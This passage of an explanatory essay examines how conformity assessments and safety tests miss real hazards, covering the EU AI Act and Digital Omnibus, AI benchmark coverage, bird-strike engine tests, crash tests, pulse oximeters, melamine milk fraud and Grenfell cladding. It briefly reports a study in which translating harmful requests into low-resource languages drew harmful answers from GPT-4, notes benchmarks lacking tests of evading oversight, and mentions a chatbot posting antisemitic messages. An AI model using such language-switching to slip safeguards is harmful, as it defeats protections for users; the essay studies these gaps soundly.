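Custom-made medical devices are the clearest case. EU law normally requires a notified body to assess higher-risk devices, but it exempts those made for a particular patient, apart from implants in the highest risk class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software whose advice on diagnosis or treatment could lead to a patient's death. The software is in the highest risk class but is not an implant, so no third party has to assess it. For that reason, it does not count as high-risk under the AI Act either. The missing assessment therefore leads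 to a scope gap, as described in the previous section, because the software is also exempt from the requirements that the assessor would have checked.

Toys are harder to classify, because their makers can often avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. Read literally, Article 6 would exclude those toys from the high-risk category. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because Article 43 sets conditions for makers of high-risk products who use standards to avoid a third party, and those conditions would be pointless if no such product could be high-risk.

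### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the AI Act, would have added an audit of the maker's quality management system to the product routes, as Jacobs and colleagues wanted. But they noticed that it also deleted the sentence requiring notified bodies to examine the AI system's technical documentation and, where necessary, test the system. Under module H, which relies on auditing the quality system, a notified body could then have approved the organisation without examining the AI at all.

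The warning does not hold for the adopted law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds the QMS audit and the follow-up audits and keeps the provisions on documentation and testing.

| Version of the law | Modules B and C | Module H |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | System only | System and QMS |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | System and QMS | QMS only |
| Adopted text, 2026 | System and QMS | System and QMS |

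Anyone who reads only the DAkkS article will not learn that lawmakers had already dealt with its concern. The journal accepted the article in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, nine days after the date on the adopted text. The final law appeared a week later as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The fix is limited because "System" in the table guarantees only an examination of the technical documentation. The notified body can demand further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must do its own where appropriate. If the provider's tests do satisfy it, it can approve an AI system without ever running it.

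The Omnibus changed only the paragraph of Article 43 on products, so providers of hiring tools and most other listed systems can still assess themselves under Annex VI. Product makers can also assess themselves if the law covering their product lets them follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, and if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. The text does not specify who then assesses the quality management system, but presumably the maker does.

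This confirms the reading Jacobs and colleagues favoured, because the law now refers explicitly to high-risk AI in products whose makers use standards to avoid third-party assessment. It is still unclear whether the talking bear is high-risk. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A toymaker could argue that conversation is entertainment, and a regulator could reply that a bear which suggests jumping off a roof is plainly dangerous. The changes to Article 6 also leave the custom-made device exception in place.

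A maker that lawfully sells even one unit of a type before the high-risk rules start (in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system) can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An AI system that gets worse because its surroundings change, while its design stays the same, could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely. The exception is high-risk systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

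### Machinery leaves the direct regime

These routes no longer apply to the forklift. The Omnibus took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products and obliged the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the ones written for the AI Act.

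The trade unions object that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. They are right about the wait, but the decision to move machinery did not cause it, because the high-risk rules for toys and lifts start on the same date. Machinery falls behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. The unions' objection to relying on standards in the meantime is more persuasive, because a standard can only explain how to meet requirements already in the law.

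They also worry that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude AI-assisted braking. The adopted definition still covers it, because the brake is meant to prevent injuries.

A less obvious problem is that the new rule requiring a notified body to audit the QMS covers only products that remain in the direct regime. The Commission has to carry over the AI Act's duties to have a QMS and to monitor products after sale, but Article 43 is not on the list of provisions it must reflect. The Machinery Regulation lets makers of machines with self-evolving safety functions choose modules B and C. A forklift maker could then be legally required to run a QMS that no outside auditor has to check, the weakness Jacobs and colleagues found in the original Act. The Commission could still avoid this when it writes the new requirements.

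A model that learned to recognise people before leaving the factory and no longer changes may get even less scrutiny, because the Machinery Regulation's rule requiring third-party assessment for machine learning covers only "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". As the forklift example shows, a model that no longer changes can also do worse in a new warehouse.

### The case for reusing existing procedures

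The Commission relied on older procedures to avoid assessing the same product twice, which was a sensible aim. Otherwise, a lift manufacturer could need one notified body for the lift and another for its AI controller, with two technical files and possibly contradictory demands. The lift assessor also knows things an AI specialist may not, such as how far a cabin travels before the brakes stop it. Extra procedures cost money, and small firms have the fewest people to handle them.

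Jacobs and colleagues found some support for this approach. The accreditation standards for notified bodies under the older laws largely match those suited to the AI Act, so existing assessors should be competent to examine both the technology and the organisation. But they object that lawmakers chose the procedures with physical hazards in mind and put avoiding extra work ahead of dealing with the new risks.

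The hazard table helps show which checks are duplicates and which cover different hazards. Two checks are duplicates if they could catch the same failures in the same way. A brake test and a test of whether a truck recognises people in dim light apply to the same product but cover different rows of the table. A single assessor and a single file therefore make sense, as long as the file contains both tests. The adopted Omnibus mostly takes this approach for products that stay in the direct regime.

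By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where AI Act requirements can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent or better protection. This power needs watching, because comparing the wording of the laws would not be enough to show that the protection is equivalent. Someone would need to show that, for each hazard the AI Act requirement covers, the product law has a test with a similar chance of catching it.

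### What AI benchmarks cover

Article 43 does not apply to general-purpose AI models, but the EU's code of practice for them lists abilities and tendencies that could contribute to systemic risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses this list as the rows of a table and public benchmarks as the columns.

The researchers reviewed the published documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, picked five common benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 with the capabilities and tendencies each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the closest match, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole set. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was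 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

More than 100,000 questions tested for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. About 56,000 tested for discriminatory bias, nearly all of them from one benchmark. Only 31 concerned offensive hacking, and five concerned autonomy. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, or conflict between AI systems.

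The code does not specify which abilities contribute to each of its four main systemic risks, so the researchers made those links themselves. The last column below counts only the questions on the ability most directly involved in each risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
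| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% coverage figure for manipulation is misleading because most of the questions it counts are about hallucination and bias. In MMLU, the largest benchmark, any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a hallucination, but a model could answer every chemistry and history question correctly and still be skilled at manipulation. Coverage drops to 0.3% if only the 642 questions on manipulation itself are counted. Prandi and colleagues conclude from the higher figure that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping, but measuring those is quite different from measuring manipulation.

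Some of the other counts also look too high. The researchers point out that most of the 9,502 questions on processing images and sound only mention images or sound in text. The labelling model also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as testing hallucination. The exam consists of difficult academic questions, so the model may have attached a standard set of labels to most of them. Those questions make up more than half of the coverage for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

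The raw totals are also inflated. The study counted 115,700 questions from MMLU, but the scored test has only about 14,000, and the rest appear to be training and practice material. Correcting the totals would leave the empty rows empty, because if the full collection has no questions on evading oversight, the scored test within it has none either.

Other tests may cover a hazard whose row is empty here. The study left out coding benchmarks and confidential evaluations by outside groups, and its own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a separate biology test. Government institutes also test models for hacking and biological risks. The study supports only the conclusion that these six benchmarks cannot show that a provider has assessed all the risks in the code.

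Prandi and colleagues suggest either one new benchmark built around the code's list or several specialised ones for the empty rows. Adding questions will not be enough for some of those rows, because a model that correctly answers a multiple-choice question about evading oversight has shown only that it knows something about the subject. They therefore also call for interactive tests that give a model a task, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave.

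Even those would leave gaps if they covered only the model. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue that assurance focuses on models in controlled settings, with too little attention to who uses them, for what purpose and with what oversight. Because they are arguing for a new kind of certification, in a paper published by the Digital Trust Council, they have a reason to stress the failings of existing methods. But the same problem arises with the forklift, because the warehouse can change while the model stays the same.

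### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out a complete assessment on a system that recognises emotions from faces. The original software ran in RIOT, an art installation where a film's story changed with the emotions the software detected in a visitor's face through a webcam. The researchers rebuilt the model so that they could fix any faults they found, and assessed it with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

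The first attempt revealed that the test data had too little information on race, age and other characteristics to show whether the system worked equally well for different groups. A fairness test on that data would have missed many differences between groups, however carefully the researchers ran it. They switched to datasets with the missing information and improved the model. Technical testing also found inconsistent performance and other problems that a review of documents alone could have missed. The new version was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

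Reliability and fairness are only two of the catalogue's six areas. The others are autonomy and control, transparency, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers' risk analysis rated some of these as medium risk, the same level as reliability and fairness, but they ran out of time to assess them. The same team also built, repaired and assessed the system, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an outsider would have reached the same verdict. It does show that an assessment can improve a product when the developer responds to a fail by fixing the problem.

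The trial does not establish compliance with the AI Act, as the researchers acknowledge. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before lawmakers finished the Act, and the catalogue cannot replace the missing harmonised standards. Once the rules apply, a company with a similar product could not certify itself if it had no harmonised standards or common specifications to follow. It would have to go to a notified body under Annex VII, because the Act treats emotion recognition as biometrics.

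## Comparing the test setup with real use

A test can measure the right property and still miss the hazard because laboratory conditions differ from ordinary use. Assessors fix the conditions to make a test reproducible, so that two laboratories testing the same product should reach the same verdict and every maker gets the same treatment. A test is representative if it resembles the product's use after sale. These aims conflict because real use varies. The pull test on the toy bear always applies the same force for the same time, while a toddler pulls at odd angles and keeps pulling until something comes off.

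### Firing birds into jet engines

*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) uses bird-strike tests on jet engines to examine this conflict. Engineers bolt an engine to an outdoor stand, run it at high power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. They prefer freshly killed birds, because a badly thawed one may contain ice or be too dry. But the rules specify only the birds' weight, so engineers can use a cheap chicken in place of a gull or a duck. Birds of the same weight differ in shape and density, and can do different amounts of damage.

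Downer describes tests with a single four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds and another of sixteen three-ounce birds. Some of those figures come from an older version of the rule. Under the current US rule, the weights and numbers depend on the engine's inlet size (*Bird ingestion*, in eCFR, the online text of federal regulations). The table shows the requirements for engines the size of those on an Airbus A320, with an inlet of 1.35 to 2.5 square metres.

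| Test | Birds | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Large single bird | One of 2.75 kg | Avoid hazards such as an uncontrolled fire; it may stop |
| Medium flock | One of 1.15 kg and three to five of 0.70 kg, within about a second | Lose no more than 25% of its thrust and run for 20 minutes |
| Small flock | Up to sixteen of 85 g | The same (not required if all the medium birds went through the blades) |
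| Large flocking bird | None; bigger engines take one of 1.85 to 2.5 kg | Keep at least half its thrust and run for 20 minutes |
| Climb, added in 2023 | One of 1.15 kg, aimed to get as much as possible into the core | Recover at least half its thrust and run for 20 minutes |

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of Canada geese after taking off from New York. Each engine swallowed at least two geese, which weigh about 3.6 kg on average, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The pilots landed on the Hudson River and everyone survived. Nothing in the table requires an engine of that size to keep running after swallowing even one goose of that weight. *Jet Engine Certification Standards* (Eschenfelder, 2000), a paper for the US Air Line Pilots Association, had pointed out nine years earlier that no jet engine in service anywhere was certified to keep running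 after swallowing a goose or a swan.

Eschenfelder also objected to the medium test bird, which then weighed 1.5 pounds, about as much as a barred owl, which lives alone. Gulls and ducks, the birds that aircraft hit most often, commonly weigh two to three pounds and fly in large flocks. A rule that took effect in December 2000 added a 2.5-pound bird for larger engines, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2012).

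The critics' argument that the test uses too few birds is weaker for small birds. Downer contrasts the sixteen in the test with an airliner that left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. But the whole aircraft killed those birds, and most of them probably never entered an engine. Eschenfelder cites a model of flock structure that predicts an engine 100 inches across would take in no more than nine starlings, four gulls or three Canada geese in 95% of encounters. On those figures, the test uses more small birds than an engine is likely to take in, but too few large ones, because the rule never requires more than one large bird to be fired at a time.

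### How full power hid a weakness

Downer reports that critics also disputed the bird's speed. The cannon fired birds at 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at takeoff and landing, but the critics wanted at least 250, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that 200 knots probably put more stress on the fan blades than a higher speed would. The pilots' association called this an unproven assumption, and Downer concluded that both sides relied on assumptions that nobody could test.

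The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) explains that an engine's front fan flings a bird outwards, away from the core, which contains the compressor stages behind the fan. Less of the bird reaches the core when the fan turns faster and the aircraft flies more slowly. The medium-bird test ran the engine at full takeoff power, which was ideal for testing the fan blades but also kept bird material out of the core. Flight 1549 was climbing at about 230 knots with its fans at about 82% speed, so the geese were more likely to get into the core, and both cores suffered major damage.

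The FAA's new test fires the bird at 261 knots with the fan at the lowest speed expected in the climb. If the engine's design keeps all bird material out of its core in this test, the maker has to run another at the fan speed used on approach to landing. This rule is better than a single fixed setting because it requires a second set of conditions when the first doesn't test the core.

General Electric argued that the old test was enough for its largest engines, partly because engineers regularly found bird remains around the core afterwards. The FAA rejected this because remains also get into the core when a bird hits the nose of the aircraft or the lip of the inlet, and because nobody can accurately measure how much of the bird went through it during a test.

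### Why regulators accept the compromise

Before the Hudson accident, the National Transportation Safety Board had asked for a tougher test that reflected the worst case, with heavier birds, full takeoff thrust and fan blades with damage from service. The FAA refused in *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007), saying that the worst combination was hard to predict and beyond what current engines could survive. It aimed to keep catastrophic accidents across the world's fleet extremely rare, and it chose the test conditions from 30 years of records covering more than 325 million flights. It left out worn blades because certification applies to undamaged engines, and it thought the test had enough margin to cover permitted wear.

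The target for large flocking birds was no more than one catastrophe per billion flight hours. After the Hudson accident, the Aerospace Industries Association reviewed about 11,300 bird ingestions and found that large flocking birds were not entering several engines at once much more often than the rule had assumed. It expected the fleet to meet the target as newer engines replaced old ones. The association represents manufacturers, but regulators sat on its committee, and it recommended reviewing the core test. Downer also accepts the compromise, and compares the alternative to making everyone drive a tank.

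This compromise is reasonable if people understand what the certificate covers. An engine that passes should survive most encounters with birds, but airports still have to keep geese away. Improving the test also costs money. The FAA estimated that adding the climb test would bring benefits of $73.7 million over 27 years, against costs of $64.0 million, so the case for it was fairly close.

### A checklist for comparing test and use

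An investigator can compare the written test procedure with a description of how people use the product, one difference at a time. Many differences will be harmless. Downer gives the example of an engine's paint, which probably doesn't matter, but notes that nobody can rule out every small difference in advance. Only differences that could plausibly change the verdict are worth pursuing.

| Compare | Question | Example of a mismatch |
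|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Do speed, power, temperature and settings match those in use? | Cars can emit far more on the road than in the laboratory |
| Severity | How much of the range seen in use does the test cover, and is it severe for every part? | Full power is hard on fan blades but protects the core |
| Direction | Does the load come from every side that it could in use? | A crash test hits only the driver's side |
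| Duration | Does the test last long enough for the failure to appear? | A chatbot gives good answers at first and bad ones after an hour |
| Ageing | Is the specimen as worn as units in service? | Simulators may not reproduce the wear that damages hip implants in patients |
| Users | Do the test subjects resemble the people who will rely on the product? | A medical sensor's test includes few people with dark skin |
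| Surroundings | What else is present in use that the laboratory leaves out? | A forklift's camera works in one warehouse but not under another's lights |

Test severity is easy to get wrong because engineers tend to assume that a test at the highest setting covers all the lower ones. The bird test shows why they should check that assumption separately for each way the product can fail.

### Crash tests that hit only the driver's side

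The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit funded entirely by car insurers. It publishes ratings and gives awards that manufacturers want, but it is not a regulator and cannot keep a car off the market. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer 25% of its front on the driver's side. This imitates a collision with a tree or the corner of another car. The test is difficult because the barrier misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash.

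Manufacturers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). To find out whether passengers had benefited as well, the institute crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Difference from the driver-side test |
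|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Small enough to be normal variation |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure almost identical, but a dummy's head slid between the front airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Small enough to be normal variation |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion into the cabin |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
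| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

All seven had the same driver-side rating, so buyers could not use it to compare passenger protection in the Tucson and the RAV4. Some of the added leg injury risk also appeared in the dummy measurements. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS small overlap tests*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) found that the outer legs of some passenger dummies took higher forces than those of the driver dummies.

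When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material only on the driver's side. A visual inspection would therefore have missed two of the four cars with large differences. Some asymmetry has an innocent explanation, because the structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell.

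A further check suggests that the test shaped the designs. The IIHS crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in its older test, which uses 40% of the car's width, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that kind of test on the opposite side, so makers of global models already had a reason to strengthen both sides. Only the IIHS ran the small overlap test, so no other country's version gave makers the same reason. Two cars are a small sample, but the explanation fits the results well.

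Every car has a driver, many carry no passenger, and the institute had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more models sooner, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. But the passenger's side mattered too, since more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

IIHS launched a passenger-side rating in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award for 2018. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports the first results. No car's structure was rated marginal or poor, and the main remaining problem was airbags that did not reliably protect the passenger's head. Many cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test, or for a similar one the government was considering.

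That comparison alone does not prove that the new test improved anything, because it compares midsize cars with small SUVs. In April 2018, though, five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating (FenderBender, 2018), compared with one of seven in 2016. By 2023, nearly every vehicle the institute tested earned a good rating on both sides.

IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) links the driver-side ratings to deaths on the road. In frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. Some of that difference may exist because better-rated cars were also safer in other ways. But the data included every kind of frontal crash, so the benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger. The study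 did not measure the effect of the passenger-side test.

### Oxygen sensors and dark skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and the device uses the ratio to estimate oxygen saturation. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light and can distort the estimate. Doctors can check a reading by taking blood from an artery, but this is slower and hurts, so they often rely on the oximeter.

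In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding, Dickson, Iwashyna and colleagues studied hospital patients whose oximeters showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%. They counted how often a blood sample taken within ten minutes showed less than 88%, which is dangerously low.

| Patients | Low oxygen missed in Black patients | Low oxygen missed in white patients |
|---|---|---|
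| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The researchers used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. The patients were also ill, so other differences between them could have contributed. Still, the same pattern appeared in both sets of hospitals.

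Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2013 asked makers to test an oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers. At least two of them, or 15% of the group if that was more, had to have dark skin. The main accuracy figure combined everyone's errors into a root mean square, which for a finger clip could be no higher than 3 percentage points. Suppose that eight volunteers each have an error of 2 points and the two with dark skin each have an error of 4. The combined figure is

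√((8 × 2² + 2 × 4²) / 10) = √6.4 ≈ 2.5

The device passes, although its error for the two darker-skinned volunteers is above the limit. The calculation also treats readings that are too high the same as readings that are too low, although only a reading that is too high hides a patient's lack of oxygen. Reporting the results for dark-skinned volunteers separately would help more than adding a few more of them.

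In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that would change both the test sample and the error calculation for pulse oximeters. It proposed testing at least 150 people, with at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone, and comparing errors between groups. FDA guidance is only a recommendation, even when final. The proposal covers only oximeters sold for medical purposes, which excludes many of the cheap ones people buy for fitness or general wellness. The volunteers would still be healthy people breathing low-oxygen air in a laboratory, so a device could be accurate for them but less accurate for patients with poor circulation.

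Crash test dummies also differ from many of the people they represent. The IIHS small overlap test uses a driver dummy the size of an average man. The federal frontal crash standard requires tests with an average male dummy and a small female one, about 4 feet 11 inches tall and 108 pounds. A woman of average size falls between the two. Engineers developed the female dummy largely by scaling down a male design, so it does not capture every difference in women's bodies.

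### Testing a model and testing the system

Evaluators often test an AI model by sending it prompts directly. The public uses the model as part of a system, which usually adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the company running the service), tools such as web search, and filters on what goes in and out. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also distinguish outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, from outcomes, the effects on people and institutions once the system is in use. A model with good outputs can still lead to bad outcomes.

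Adding tools can make a model more capable. xAI reported in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6% with them. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would underestimate such a system by testing the model without its tools.

They can also make it behave worse. The same month, xAI's chatbot on the social network X posted antisemitic messages. The company blamed an update to code that fed instructions and other users' posts to the bot, and said the underlying model was not the cause. If so, retesting the model by itself would not have revealed the problem.

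Human users make an even larger difference. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

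The researchers also replaced the people with simulated patients played by a language model, but the results did not reliably predict how real users would do. This matters because tests with simulated users are cheap and easy to repeat. The three models tested are now well behind the best, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Higher scores on medical questions would not show this improvement, because the older models already scored well.

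Long conversations are another common mismatch between testing and use. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville took tasks that models could do from a single complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal the instruction one piece at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by 39% on average. The models tended to guess before they had all the information and then stick with the guess. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the pieces back into one message, so the conversation had caused it, not the rewording.

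OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress could become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of single questions cannot detect that decline.

The language of the test matters too. The clearest measurement is from 2023, when researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with about 1% for the English originals. GPT-4 is obsolete and the exact figures won't apply to current models, but an English-only test still provides very little evidence about how a toy sold in Poland will respond in Polish.

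### Whether varied tests can be fair

The usual objection to more realistic tests is that they are harder to repeat. If one car hits a tree and another hits a van, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the car or the crash. Even in the tightly controlled IIHS tests, the differences between the two sides of the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be due to chance. More variation would hide larger differences unless the institute crashed many more cars.

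A regulator also has to defend its verdict in court. The 1966 American law on car safety requires standards to be stated in objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court took this to mean that a test must give identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated. It found that the government had specified parts of its crash dummy too loosely, such as the flexibility of the neck, and sent the rule back to be fixed. The decision delayed a requirement for airbags or other automatic protection. A rule that simply required laboratories to crash cars in a realistic variety of ways would probably not survive the same challenge.

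The objection is strong against vague tests but much weaker against additional exact ones. The passenger-side crash is as repeatable as the driver-side crash, and the FAA's climb test has a fixed speed and weight, like the older bird tests. Each made testing more representative by adding an exact test for a condition that the earlier tests had left out. Insurers could add a test faster than a regulator could. The IIHS went from its trial crashes to a published rating in 16 months, while the FAA's rule came more than 14 years after Flight 1549 and applies only to engines whose makers sought certification after it took effect.

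A test procedure can include random choices and still be precise. A laboratory could toss a coin to decide which side of a car to crash, after the maker has finished the design. Each crash would follow a fully specified method, and a maker that wanted a good rating would have to strengthen both sides. An AI evaluator could draw languages, conversation lengths and system prompts at random from a published list, and record the draw so that others could rerun the test. Results would vary more than under fixed conditions, so the evaluator would need to run enough conversations that the verdict didn't depend on the luck of the draw.

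Neither approach helps with conditions that nobody thought to list. An evaluator has to start from records of actual use to cover those. In deployment simulation, for example, a new AI model responds to conversations that users had with an earlier model.

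## Checking that the measured quantity tracks the harm

A test can copy real use exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a laboratory puts the talking bear in 200 homes for a month, records every conversation and counts the swear words. A bear that suggested jumping off the roof would still get a perfect score if it didn't swear.

The number of swear words is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the harm or property that matters. Nearly every test relies on one, and a proxy is useful as long as products with better scores also do less harm. An investigator can check this by looking for a product that scores well but is harmful. If no real example is available, the investigator can construct a hypothetical one by writing down how the score is calculated, listing everything that would raise it, and crossing out whatever would also make the product safer. The remaining items are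 ways a product could pass without being safe.

One such product proves that the proxy can fail, but not that it fails often. The product matters more if someone is likely to make it, which usually depends on the financial incentive.

### Nitrogen in place of protein

Dairies pay for milk partly by its protein content. The standard test, which the Danish chemist Johan Kjeldahl published in 1883, measures nitrogen instead. The laboratory boils the sample in sulphuric acid, converts its nitrogen to ammonia and measures the ammonia. Milk protein is about 15.7% nitrogen, so multiplying the amount of nitrogen by about 6.38 gives the protein content. This works well for ordinary milk because nearly all its nitrogen is in protein.

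A test that estimates protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying by 6.38 also counts nitrogen from other substances. Melamine, a cheap industrial chemical used to make hard plastics, is two-thirds nitrogen by mass, so one gram of it reads as 0.667 × 6.38 ≈ 4.25 grams of protein.

In an invented example, a dealer buys 1,000 grams of milk containing 32 grams of protein and adds 250 grams of water. The protein content falls from 3.2% to 2.56%, below the 2.95% minimum that China then set for raw milk. To reach the minimum, the diluted milk has to test as containing 36.9 grams of protein, 4.9 grams more than it does. Each gram of melamine registers as 4.25 grams of protein, so the dealer needs only 4.9 / 4.25 ≈ 1.15 grams of it and has 25% more milk to sell.

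Dealers in China did much the same, and in 2008 their milk turned up in infant formula. Melamine combined with uric acid in babies' kidneys and formed stones. By the end of November, China's health ministry had counted about 294,000 affected children, more than 50,000 of whom had been hospitalized, and six deaths that the formula may have caused. The best-known producer was Sanlu, a dairy company in Hebei province, but the government tested formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22.

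Enforcement was weak too. Sanlu had received complaints for months before the recall, and the government had exempted its products from routine inspection. But more inspectors would still have passed the milk if they had relied on the nitrogen test. The authorities also had a warning in 2007, when melamine added to wheat gluten in China for the same reason killed cats and dogs in North America.

In October 2008 China published laboratory methods for detecting melamine itself and set limits of 1 milligram per kilogram in infant formula and 2.5 in other dairy products. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, adopted the same limits for powdered formula and other foods in 2010. The invented dealer's milk contains about 920 milligrams per kilogram, far above either limit, so it would fail.

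This solved the problem of melamine, but a dealer could switch to another chemical that contains nitrogen, such as urea. A more general solution is to add an acid that makes the protein clump together, filter out the clumps and measure their nitrogen. Melamine and urea mostly stay in the liquid. Chemists knew this method before 2008, but it takes an extra step. China also reduced the incentive to cheat in 2010 by lowering the minimum protein content of raw milk to 2.8%, though critics said this lowered quality.

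### What Class 0 measured

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The building's new cladding included panels of solid polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin aluminium sheets. The public inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) explains how such panels could satisfy official guidance in England. The guidance recommended that the outer surface of walls more than 18 metres high be rated Class 0, a British fire rating, or meet a European alternative. A product could earn Class 0 by passing two tests.

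In one test, the laboratory fixes a sample 225 millimetres square to the front of a small combustion chamber, with its edges covered, and heats its face for 20 minutes. The temperature of the gases in the chimney shows roughly how much heat the sample gives off. In the other, the laboratory places a larger sample at right angles to a hot panel, lights one corner, and measures how far the flame travels along the surface. The flame must travel no further than 165 millimetres in ten minutes, not counting burning material that drips off.

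Both tests were designed mainly for room linings. The engineers who developed the first had compared its results with small-scale room fires, which gave them some evidence that it worked for that purpose, but much weaker evidence that it worked for a fire climbing the outside of a tower.

It is easy to design, on paper, a dangerous product that passes both tests, such as a panel with a thin aluminium skin over a combustible polyethylene core. The aluminium shields the polyethylene from the flame, and the plastic can melt and flow away without catching fire. If the skin holds, the result does not reveal that the core is combustible. On a building, a large fire can reach the edges and joints of the panels and burn for much longer than the test flame.

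A square metre of panel with a 3-millimetre core contains about 2.8 kilograms of polyethylene, which releases roughly 130 megajoules when it burns. About 35 square metres of panel hold as much energy as the stack of timber that laboratories burn in a full-scale cladding test.

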